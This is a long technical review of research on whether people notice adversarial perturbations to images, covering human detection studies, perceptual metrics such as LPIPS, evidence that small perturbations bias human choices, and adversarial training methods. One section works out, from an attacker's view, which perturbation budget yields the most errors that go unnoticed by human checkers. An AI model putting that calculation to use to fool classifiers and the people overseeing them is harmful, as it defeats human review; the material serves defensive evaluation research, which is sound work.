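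For faces, the choice of attack mattered more than the nominal budget. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested four attacks that use only a model's outputs. Eleven workers judged whether each face had been digitally altered or said they couldn't tell, and the majority answer counted. The majority correctly judged 47% of the images attacked with NES at a budget of 10 and 64% at a budget of 16. With the Square attack, it correctly judged 95% at a budget of 16.

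Square uses its full budget every time, whereas NES stops as soon as the model no longer matches the face to its owner. At a budget of 16, the average L2 size of the perturbations was 5.4 for NES and 11.6 for Square. Reporting only the budget would hide this difference, so experimenters should also report the size of the perturbations that people saw.

The accuracies combine results for altered and unaltered faces, so they aren't detection rates. Majority voting also makes a weak ability look stronger. If individual workers were right 55% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority of eleven would be right 63% of the time. The 64% for NES could therefore come from workers who individually did little better than guessing. The paper doesn't state which norm the budget limits, so a budget of 16 here may not mean 16/255.

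Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues had the impression that perturbations were easier to see in brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, but they didn't test this separately. Their impression fits the idea that noise is easier to see in smooth areas.

### Whether a better metric can replace observers

Human studies are slow, so researchers would like a formula that predicts what people notice. The best-known candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. If φ(x) is the list of normalised activations for a picture x, the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used is:

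d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, so LPIPS can take account of a pixel's surroundings, which a pixel norm can't. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each size and compared it with the share of pairs that participants called different. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation was 0.94. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched participants' answers better than the L2 norm did.

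That 0.94 describes averages over many pictures, which cancel out most of the differences between pictures. It shows that LPIPS can rank attacks of different types and sizes, but not that it can pick out the photographs in which a given attack is easy to see. The weak correlations for individual images in Fazlija and colleagues' study suggest that this second task is harder.

LPIPS also becomes less reliable when an attacker optimises against it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that search for the most harmful perturbation within an LPIPS limit. At the same limits, people noticed LPA much more often:

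| LPIPS limit | PPGD called different | LPA called different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

If LPIPS matched perception, perturbations at the same LPIPS distance would be equally visible. Some of the difference in visibility may arise because PPGD doesn't always use its full budget. But a strong attack also tends to find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests, so a metric used to limit an attack is a poor predictor of whether people will notice the result.

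Liu and colleagues compared 24 metrics with their detection rates. The table gives rank correlations for five of the metrics. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and SSIM are higher for more similar pictures, so a correlation close to −1 is a good result for them.

| Metric | Original beside the image | With reference images | Image alone | Noise attacks only, with reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
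| L∞ norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The correlation of 0.05 between L∞ and visibility is due in large part to the choice of attacks, so it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Liu and colleagues gave six of the nine evasion attacks in their measurements the same budget. Those six have the same average L∞ value, so L∞ can't be used to rank them. The rising detection rates in the other studies suggest that a study running one attack at many budgets would find a strong correlation.

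Ranking the attacks by L∞ would have misplaced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the total change small but doesn't cap the change to each value. Its L∞ value was slightly higher than those of the six attacks, but its L2 value was less than a third of theirs. When people had the original for comparison, they noticed it less often than any other attack, in 23.3% of pairs.

For noise attacks, LPIPS did no better than PSNR, which is only a rescaled average of the squared changes. It did better when the comparison included patches, filters and other kinds of attack and people didn't have the original, but all five metrics got worse as participants had less to compare with. They measure distance from the original, and the Instagram filter results showed that an image can be far from the original without looking abnormal to someone who has never seen the original.

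The metrics also didn't reflect the effect of image content. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of scores in all six of their datasets, but people's detection rates depended on whether the picture was a photograph or a digit on a clean background. A metric can therefore correlate well overall and still not show in which datasets noise is easier to see.

Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily help. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that DSSIM, a dissimilarity score based on SSIM, rose almost in step with the L2 norm, so reporting both added little information. Neither predicted human accuracy well. The Bandits attack at a budget of 20 and the Square attack at 12 had the same average DSSIM, 0.033, but the majority judged 54% of the Bandits images correctly and 71% of the Square images.

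A metric's distances also depend on which network it uses. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network they had attacked. At the macaw's visibility threshold, this distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise, although both changes were equally noticeable by definition. The attack works by changing what the network computes, so distances measured in that network exaggerate how different the picture looks to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this problem in their evaluations by measuring distance with AlexNet and attacking other models.

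At very low distortion, LPIPS may be less useful than the older, hand-made models of masking. Fernandez and colleagues considered using LPIPS to hide their changes but found that it captured the effects of texture and brightness less well than those models, though they give no figures for this. Metrics can also rank images differently. Of their two seaside pictures, the one with visible noise in the sky had the higher PSNR (36.4 decibels compared with 34.4), while the one with better-hidden changes had the higher SSIM (0.94 compared with 0.91).

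None of these correlations gives a detection threshold. A metric may rank attacks correctly without showing where in the ranking people begin to notice the perturbation, so researchers need human responses to find that point. They need new responses when they change the type of attack, the kind of image or the viewing conditions.

A metric is more useful for planning the study. An experimenter can use local entropy or a masking model to sort candidate photographs from smooth to heavily textured, then draw equal numbers from each part of the range. Reporting the detection rate separately for each group would show whether an overall rate of 40% is similar across every kind of picture, or whether people notice the perturbation nearly always against a plain sky and almost never in foliage.

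## Perturbations that influence people who do not notice them

A detection rate measures only what people say they noticed. If someone calls a perturbed photograph of an omelette clean, we still don't know whether the perturbation made the omelette look very slightly more like a cat to them, because they were only asked whether the image had been altered.

A yes-or-no test can miss a weak ability to detect perturbations. Suppose a cautious observer has a d′ of 0.5 and calls 1% of clean images perturbed. Signal detection theory predicts that this person will correctly label only about 3% of perturbed images, which looks like an almost complete failure to notice. But the same person will be right about 64% of the time when asked to pick the perturbed image from a pair.

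Experimenters can also use a forced choice to ask what a picture looks like rather than whether it was altered, for example which of two pictures looks more like a cat. If the perturbation had no effect, people would pick each picture equally often in the long run, so if they consistently favour the one perturbed towards "cat", the perturbation has influenced them, whether or not they noticed it.

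### Brief images and a large perturbation

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations that fool networks also make people misclassify images. They used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to work on other systems. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye blurs anything away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget was 32/255.

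Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns that limited how long participants could process it. The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to label the image, for example as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a weak influence can show up as extra mistakes.

Extra mistakes could also mean that the noise simply made the pictures harder to see. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version has the same amount and texture of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. It fooled two test networks on at most 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The table shows how many participants were less accurate with the unflipped perturbation, as Elsayed and colleagues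 report in the paper's supplement:

| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", at a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, participants chose the perturbation's target class more than half of the time. Noise that only hid detail would not push people towards one particular wrong answer.

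The experiment shows that perturbations can influence people, but not that they can do so unnoticed, because Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the perturbations large enough to see on the screen. The perturbations were still small enough that people with unlimited time would name the right class.

### Pairs of images and unlimited time

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested smaller perturbations with longer viewing times. The two research teams overlap, and the first experiment in the 2023 paper is the 2018 experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. The paper reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped perturbation.

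In the new experiments, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side until they chose between them. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so participants couldn't choose based on the obvious content.

| Experiment | The two versions | Example question | Participants | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which looks more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
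| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? (or truck-like, in other blocks) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The researchers used budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The bias grew with the budget in all three experiments and was statistically significant even at 2/255.

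The perturbations' influence on people was very small. At a perturbation size of 2/255, participants in Experiment 4 gave the answer that matched the perturbation 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations gave the matching answer 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random guesses between two answers, it determined 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

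An effect this small can't be detected in one person's answers. Each participant judged 96 pairs, not counting attention checks, or 24 at each budget if the researchers divided them evenly. A bias of 2 percentage points raises the expected number of matching answers from 12 to about 12.5. Researchers can tell the bias from chance only by pooling the answers of all 389 participants, which come to more than 9,000 at each budget.

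This comparison understates the gap between people and models because the task does not offer the obvious answer as a choice. When participants classified single images in the ordinary way, they made few errors even at a perturbation limit of 16/255, which is usually enough to make an undefended network choose the wrong class.

Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask participants whether they saw a difference between the two images. Elsayed and Mozer, two members of the team, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but they give no figures. A person can also feel unsure which omelette is more cat-like while seeing clearly that the two pictures differ. Elsayed and Mozer describe their example at 16/255 as "more obviously manipulated" than the one at 2/255, so some of the bias at high budgets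 probably came from people who saw the perturbation.

Unnoticed influence is more plausible at 2/255. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people who saw each image for one second called pairs at that budget different only slightly more often than identical pairs. But Veerabadran and colleagues' participants had unlimited time, and in Experiments 2 and 4 they compared two perturbed images, which can differ by up to 4 levels when each is within 2 levels of the original. Most participants probably missed the difference at 2/255, but the experiments didn't measure whether they noticed it.

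### Neurons that respond to changes people miss

Guo and colleagues measured how well people detect adversarial perturbations in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. At an L2 size of 1, people were 51% accurate, barely above the 50% expected by chance, yet neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex responded measurably to such perturbations.

The researchers recorded from 21 sites in this part of the brain and fitted a network to predict how each site would respond to a picture. They used the network to compute perturbations that would change the predicted response as much as possible. They showed the monkey clean and perturbed pictures for a tenth of a second each and used the recordings to improve the network. Between the second and sixth days, the response to perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold. A better network might have found stronger perturbations,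 so the measured sensitivity is a minimum.

With larger perturbations, averaging 4.0 in L2 size, pictures from a category that a site normally responded to weakly produced as much activity as pictures from its preferred category. At size 10, these pictures produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks.

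The 51% accuracy applies only to size 1, so it doesn't show that people would miss the perturbations that had these larger effects. The researchers also didn't test whether the monkey mistook one object for another. To explain why neurons are so sensitive when primate vision seems so robust, Guo and colleagues suggest that object recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain may correct the disturbance at the population level or in a later area.

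### Why an L2 size is not a perturbation budget

An L2 size combines the changes to every colour value, so it depends on how many values the picture has. If there are n values and none changes by more than ε, the L2 size can be at most:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n

Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were far larger than the ones people missed in Guo and colleagues' test. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the largest L2 size at a budget of 32/255 is √150,528 × 32/255, or about 48.7.

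| L∞ budget | Largest L2 size, 224 × 224 photograph | Largest L2 size, 32 × 32 thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 7.0 |

An L2 size only narrows the budget to a range. In the photograph, an L2 size of 1 could mean changing every value by about 0.66 levels or changing a single value by 255 levels. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1.73. The range also depends on image size. In a thumbnail, an L2 size of 1 spread evenly changes every value by 4.6 levels.

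An L2 size can also make a large change sound small. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) describes perturbations with an L2 size of 30 as "low-norm", because two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes every colour value by nearly 20 levels, well above the budgets at which people usually notice noise.

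Participants in one study saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations of size 30 from an adversarially trained model changed about 90% of the answers, while those from an ordinary model had little effect. The researchers could also steer people to a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. They didn't ask whether the images looked altered. Someone who sees a dog image altered to look convincingly like a bird may not suspect tampering, even though the change would be obvious next to the original.

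### Obscured detail, forced answers and the choice of images

The perturbation in the brief-exposure experiment may have covered details that people need to tell the two classes apart. The upside-down control doesn't rule this out, because the flipped noise covers different details. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of images with the unflipped perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The researchers accept that obscured detail could explain part of the original effect.

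A preference for the clearer image can't easily explain Experiment 4. The same two images appeared whether the question was which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck, and people tended to pick a different image for each question. If they had been choosing the clearer image, they would have picked the same one for both questions. Experiments 2 and 3 are weaker evidence against this explanation. Sharpening a cat could make it look more cat-like, and in Experiment 3 the images perturbed towards the target class looked more distorted than the mirrored controls, although a further test suggested that people weren't choosing by distortion.

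Forced answers can make lucky guesses look like recognition, so Borji includes a "Cannot tell" button in the protocol for naming objects in distorted pictures. In the paired experiments, random guessing pulls the result towards 50%, so it would hide a bias rather than create one. But if people could answer "neither", they would probably do so for most pairs of omelettes, and the bias might never affect an ordinary decision. Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have led some to look for features that a machine would use.

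The choice of images and answer options can matter even more. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed an experiment with "fooling images", mostly abstract patterns that networks confidently label as objects. Nearly 90% of participants had chosen the network's label more often than chance, but the average participant chose it for about 10% of the images, where chance was 2%. In a new experiment with four possible labels, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but 28.5% of the time when the other labels also fitted the pattern's obvious features, close to the 25% expected by chance.

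The paired experiments compare two versions of the same photograph, which avoids much of the problem with fooling images, which are not small perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias for every target class or pair of classes they tested, and no sign that a few unusual images produced the result in Experiment 4. The size of the bias varied between classes, and it may also depend on the model used to make the perturbation. In a further experiment, people tended to choose perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another, over those from convolutional networks, which build up from local patterns. The 2-point bias is therefore an average for particular images and models, and other perturbations at the same budget could have more or less influence.

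### Extensions since 2023

No independent team seems to have repeated the paired experiments at low budgets. Later work has mostly extended the research on neurons and on adversarially trained models.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded from three monkeys and used perturbations to raise the activity of chosen neural sites while mostly sparing nearby ones. One site produced 54 to 294 spikes per second for clean pictures and an average of 514 for perturbed ones. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and ran no detection test. They suggest that many different patterns of activity may correspond to much the same perception. If so, a perturbation could strongly affect these neurons without changing what anyone sees or decides.

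McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, studied networks that predict human brain scans. In pilot data, an L2 size of 5 was below the threshold at which people detect noise, but perturbations of that size greatly changed the predictions of ordinary networks. They did not measure the effect of such targeted noise on people's brain responses, which they state is unknown.

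Adversarially trained models produce some of the strongest effects on people and monkeys, but they do not necessarily classify pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two of four such models confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels. On the images designed to set it against another model, each model predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority answer of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. These images differ from photographs by much more than a small perturbation, but the result is a reason to measure influence on people directly instead of estimating it from a robust model.

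### Measuring both noticing and influence

A perturbation is "undetected" if people did not report it in a particular task. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255 when asked whether a bird photograph was perturbed. We can't tell from this whether the perturbations would have changed which of two species they chose for an ambiguous bird.

When a person checks a model's answers, the check is not fully independent if an unnoticed perturbation pushes the person towards the same wrong answer as the model. A bias of 2 points in a forced choice is unlikely to matter for a clear picture, but its effect on borderline pictures is unknown. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether perturbations could change impressions such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

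To test whether influence goes unnoticed, experimenters need to measure influence and detection with the same people and images. They could first ask which image in each pair looks more cat-like, without mentioning tampering. They could then show the pairs again, mixed with pairs of identical images, and ask whether the two images in each pair differ. A bias in the first task would be evidence of unnoticed influence if an equivalence test also showed that the group's sensitivity in the second was too low to matter.

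Analysing only the participants who scored at chance on the second task would be a mistake. When each person gives few answers, some people who can see the difference will score at chance through bad luck. Any bias in their earlier choices would then look like unnoticed influence.

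## Combining human detection with attack success to compare budgets

For an attacker who must fool a model without a person noticing, the best perturbation budget depends on how quickly the attack's success rate and people's detection rate rise as the budget grows. A larger budget never makes the model harder to fool, because every perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, but people notice larger perturbations more often. Ideally, both rates should be measured on the same kind of picture.

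Redgrave and Czajka measured both on bird photographs. Besides running the survey, they trained classifiers to recognise the 200 species in the same collection and attacked them with AutoAttack at the same four budgets. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50, averaged over five training runs:

| Training of ResNet50 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
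| Standard adversarial training, at 8/255 | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |

A change of one level (1/255) makes the undefended model misclassify 99.8% of the photographs it would otherwise get right. Raising the budget to 8/255 adds at most 0.15 percentage points of errors, so the attacker gains almost nothing by making the perturbation easier to see. DenseNet121 behaves similarly, with accuracy falling from 76.88% to 0.05% at 1/255.

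The adversarially trained model loses accuracy gradually, by 6.8 points at 1/255 and 30 points at 8/255, so an attacker gains from each increase in the budget. But its clean accuracy is 39 points lower than the undefended model's.

### Why adversarial training costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains this trade-off with an artificial task in which each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time and is hard to change. Many other features are random and only weakly related to the label, each with an average of +η for one label and −η for the other, where η is small. A classifier that averages enough of these weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can reverse the weak features' averages, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

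Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for this task. If the reliable feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most:

p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, a classifier that correctly labels 99% of clean examples can correctly label at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature correctly labels 95% of both.

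Real images also seem to contain useful but fragile features. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) perturbed medical images until a model gave a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new model on those images with the wrong labels. The only patterns that matched the new labels were the fragile ones from the perturbations. The new model reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue images with their correct labels, compared with 11% by chance. Adversarial training at 4/255, which reduces a model's reliance on such patterns, lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points across five kinds of medical image. It raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 57% and 74%.

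Distinguishing 200 bird species may depend especially heavily on fine, fragile detail, which would help explain the 39-point loss.

### Leaving the important pixels alone

Redgrave and Czajka developed their method, Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training (SIP-AT), to reduce this loss. It starts with a map M that marks the important parts of each training picture with 1 and everything else with 0. During training, the software computes an ordinary adversarial perturbation δ and removes it from the important parts:

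δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

The model can then learn from fragile details on the bird while still learning to resist changes to the background. In the tests, the attacker can change any pixel.

Redgrave and Czajka tried two kinds of map. The human maps use outlines of the birds drawn by people. For the synthetic maps, they computed how strongly each colour value affects an adversarially trained DenseNet121 and marked the smallest set of values that accounts for more than half of the total effect. The synthetic maps sometimes include useful background objects, such as a hummingbird feeder.

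They compared SIP-AT with three other methods that aim to preserve clean accuracy. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against giving the same answer to clean and perturbed versions. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses perturbations just strong enough to cause a mistake, instead of the most damaging ones. PART gives a smaller perturbation budget to pixels the model treats as unimportant.

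| Training of ResNet50 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| TRADES | 51.06% | 39.71% | 27.87% | 10.32% | 1.14% |
| PART | 46.68% | 38.00% | 30.07% | 17.54% | 4.19% |
| FAT | 53.19% | 43.95% | 35.26% | 20.89% | 5.60% |
| SIP-AT, human maps | 52.28% | 42.65% | 33.74% | 19.55% | 5.04% |
| SIP-AT, synthetic maps | 57.21% | 43.97% | 31.68% | 13.67% | 1.64% |

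The ranking depends on the budget. SIP-AT with synthetic maps is joint first at 1/255 but second to last at 8/255, while standard adversarial training rises from last to third.

These results don't show that SIP-AT is the best defence against small perturbations of bird photographs. With ResNet50, FAT and the synthetic-map version tie at 1/255, where the 0.02-point gap is much smaller than the variation between training runs. FAT does better at every larger budget, and with DenseNet121 it is ahead at all four. Synthetic maps have a clear advantage only in clean accuracy, which is 4.0 points higher than FAT's on ResNet50 and 2.7 points higher on DenseNet121.

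SIP-AT did better on the small CIFAR-10 images, where it beat the other methods at every budget with ResNet-18. With the larger WideResNet, it scored higher than standard adversarial training at 1/255 (81.3% versus 80.1%) but much lower at 8/255 (36.5% versus 45.5%).

Redgrave and Czajka trained all the defended models at 8/255, so they don't test the most obvious defense against small perturbations, which is to train on them. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives CIFAR-10 results for a fast form of adversarial training at several budgets. The model had 89.0% clean accuracy and 76.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, 79.8% and 42.4% at 8/255, and 71.1% and 32.1% at 12/255. A defender who needs protection only against small perturbations can therefore give up less clean accuracy.

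### Counting the errors that nobody notices

A simple calculation combines the model's failures with people's detection rates. If A(0) is clean accuracy, A(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε and D(ε) is the detection rate, then:

unnoticed attack-caused errors = [A(0) − A(ε)] × [1 − D(ε)]

The first bracket is the share of images that the model gets right when they are clean and wrong when they are attacked. The second is the share of perturbations that people miss.

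Redgrave and Czajka don't print their detection rates, so the table uses assumed rates of 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The 60% and 80% rates roughly match their description of the results at 4/255 and 8/255. The 20% and 30% rates are guesses, and 20% is probably too high for perturbations that people "almost always missed".

| Budget | Assumed detection rate | Undefended ResNet50 | With standard adversarial training |
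|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 20% | 58.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 2/255 | 30% | 51.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 4/255 | 60% | 29.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 8/255 | 80% | 14.7 points | 6.0 points |

Each point represents one unnoticed error per 100 attacked photographs. Against the undefended model, the smallest budget causes four times as many unnoticed errors as the largest. Against the adversarially trained model, unnoticed errors peak at an intermediate budget, because perturbations of 1/255 rarely fool the model and people notice most perturbations of 8/255.

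A larger budget helps the attacker only if it multiplies the number of errors by more than it divides the share of perturbations that people miss. For the adversarially trained model, going from 1/255 to 2/255 multiplies the errors by 1.82 and divides the share missed by only 1.14. From 2/255 to 4/255, the two factors are almost equal, at 1.71 and 1.75. From 4/255 to 8/255, the errors grow by a factor of 1.41 while the share missed halves.

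The exact peak is therefore uncertain. If people detected 58% of the perturbations at 4/255 instead of 60%, the peak would move from 2/255 to 4/255. Lower detection rates at the small budgets would make 2/255 the clear peak. For example, with rates of 5% at 1/255 and 10% at 2/255, the adversarially trained model would have 6.5 and 11.2 points of unnoticed errors, respectively.

Detection rates from Laidlaw and colleagues change the result more. Their participants noticed 7%, 11% and 39% of L∞ perturbations at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With those rates, the adversarially trained model has 11.6, 18.9 and 18.3 points of unnoticed errors, so the larger budgets become more dangerous. For the undefended model, small budgets still produce more unnoticed errors, with 68.6 points at 2/255 and 45.0 at 8/255.

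The smallest budget doesn't cause the most unnoticed errors for every undefended model either. On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-18 still classified 39% of thumbnails correctly at 1/255. With the detection rates assumed in the table, its unnoticed errors would rise from 42 points at 1/255 to 60 at 2/255, then fall to 37 at 4/255. People may notice perturbations in thumbnails at quite different rates from those assumed, but the example shows that the budget causing the most unnoticed errors depends on how much accuracy the smallest perturbation leaves.

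### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two shares assumes that they are independent, so that people are equally likely to notice a perturbation whether or not it fools the model. This could easily be wrong. The model might classify a bird against a plain sky correctly even under attack, and the same sky would make the noise easy to see. The perturbations that people miss would then be more likely to succeed than the ones they notice.

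Whether attack success and human detection are independent hardly matters for the undefended model, since nearly every attack works. If people miss 80% of the perturbations in the photographs the model would otherwise get right, the total at 1/255 must be between 58.8 and 59.0 points. For the adversarially trained model at 4/255, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 13.9 points. An experimenter could remove this uncertainty by recording, for each photograph, whether the attack worked and whether people noticed the perturbation.

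The calculation also uses the same detection rates for both models, although perturbations computed against an adversarially trained model may be easier or harder to notice.

Another assumption is that noticing a perturbation prevents the harm. An operator who notices grain in a photograph may discard it without knowing which bird it shows. That stops an attacker who needed a particular wrong answer, but not one who wanted to keep the picture out of the system. People also reject genuine pictures that look suspicious. If the false-alarm rate is also 20%, catching 20% of the perturbations at 1/255 means rejecting a fifth of the genuine pictures.

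The formula compares budgets for one model and can mislead when used to compare different models. At 1/255, standard adversarial training has the fewest attack-caused errors, partly because it classified so few photographs correctly before the attack. SIP-AT with synthetic maps has almost twice as many unnoticed attack-caused errors at that budget (10.6 points), yet it classifies 44% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 28% for standard adversarial training.

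A fairer comparison counts every wrong answer that gets through, including the model's ordinary mistakes. If the attacker perturbs a share q of the images, the total is:

(1 − q) × [1 − A(0)] + q × [1 − A(ε)] × [1 − D(ε)]

For ResNet50 and the assumed detection rates, FAT gives a lower total than ordinary training only if the attacker perturbs more than 37% of the images at 1/255. At 8/255, the threshold rises to 95%, because people catch most of the perturbations and FAT resists few of the rest. FAT loses an unusually large amount of clean accuracy on bird species, and a smaller loss would lower both thresholds.

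### Benchmark budgets and scores in 2026

Most published robust accuracies are for the RobustBench budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, larger than the budgets that produce the most unnoticed errors in the table. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification in earlier work for the usual budgets. The common argument is that no change within the budget should alter the correct label, but this would support many other budgets too.

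The table shows the most robust model in each ranking, as Bunzel reported in July 2026:

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy of all ranked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (thumbnails in 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these scores are not necessarily the best to date. Researchers have reported higher robust accuracy on ImageNet for very large models trained on images from across the web. The ranked models are still in regular use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, tests 17 of them. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a new final stage to existing adversarially trained models to make them more robust,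 and retrains only the classifier.

Progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may have a limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy. They predict from these curves that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training. They estimate that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Better training methods could change the forecast.

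A model that ranks high at 8/255 doesn't necessarily rank high at 1/255. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 is at least as high as at 8/255, but it can't exceed its clean accuracy. In the bird results, standard adversarial training ranked third at 8/255 but last at 1/255 because it reduced clean accuracy.

### Accuracy as a curve

Reporting robust accuracy over a range of budgets lets readers choose the part of the range that matters to them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted such curves for eight CIFAR-10 models and found a defence that beat standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but did worse at 0.15 (about 38/255). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may also arise because each model is most robust at a different budget. An undefended model would then be the best choice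 for a budget of zero.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, draw the curves with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest one found for image x, then:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

Searching once for the smallest successful perturbation of each image gives the accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each budget. A search can miss the true minimum, so Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation they find for each image.

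All ten ImageNet models tested moved by at least two places in the ranking as the L∞ budget varied. Only one pair of models changed order above the usual budget of 4/255, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where people are also less likely to notice the perturbations.

They also summarise each curve in one number, the Defense Optimality Index. It is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model on each image. This avoids choosing a single budget, but the index gives every level of perturbation the same weight, whether or not people would notice it. A defender worried about unnoticed errors would give less weight to budgets at which people usually notice the perturbation.

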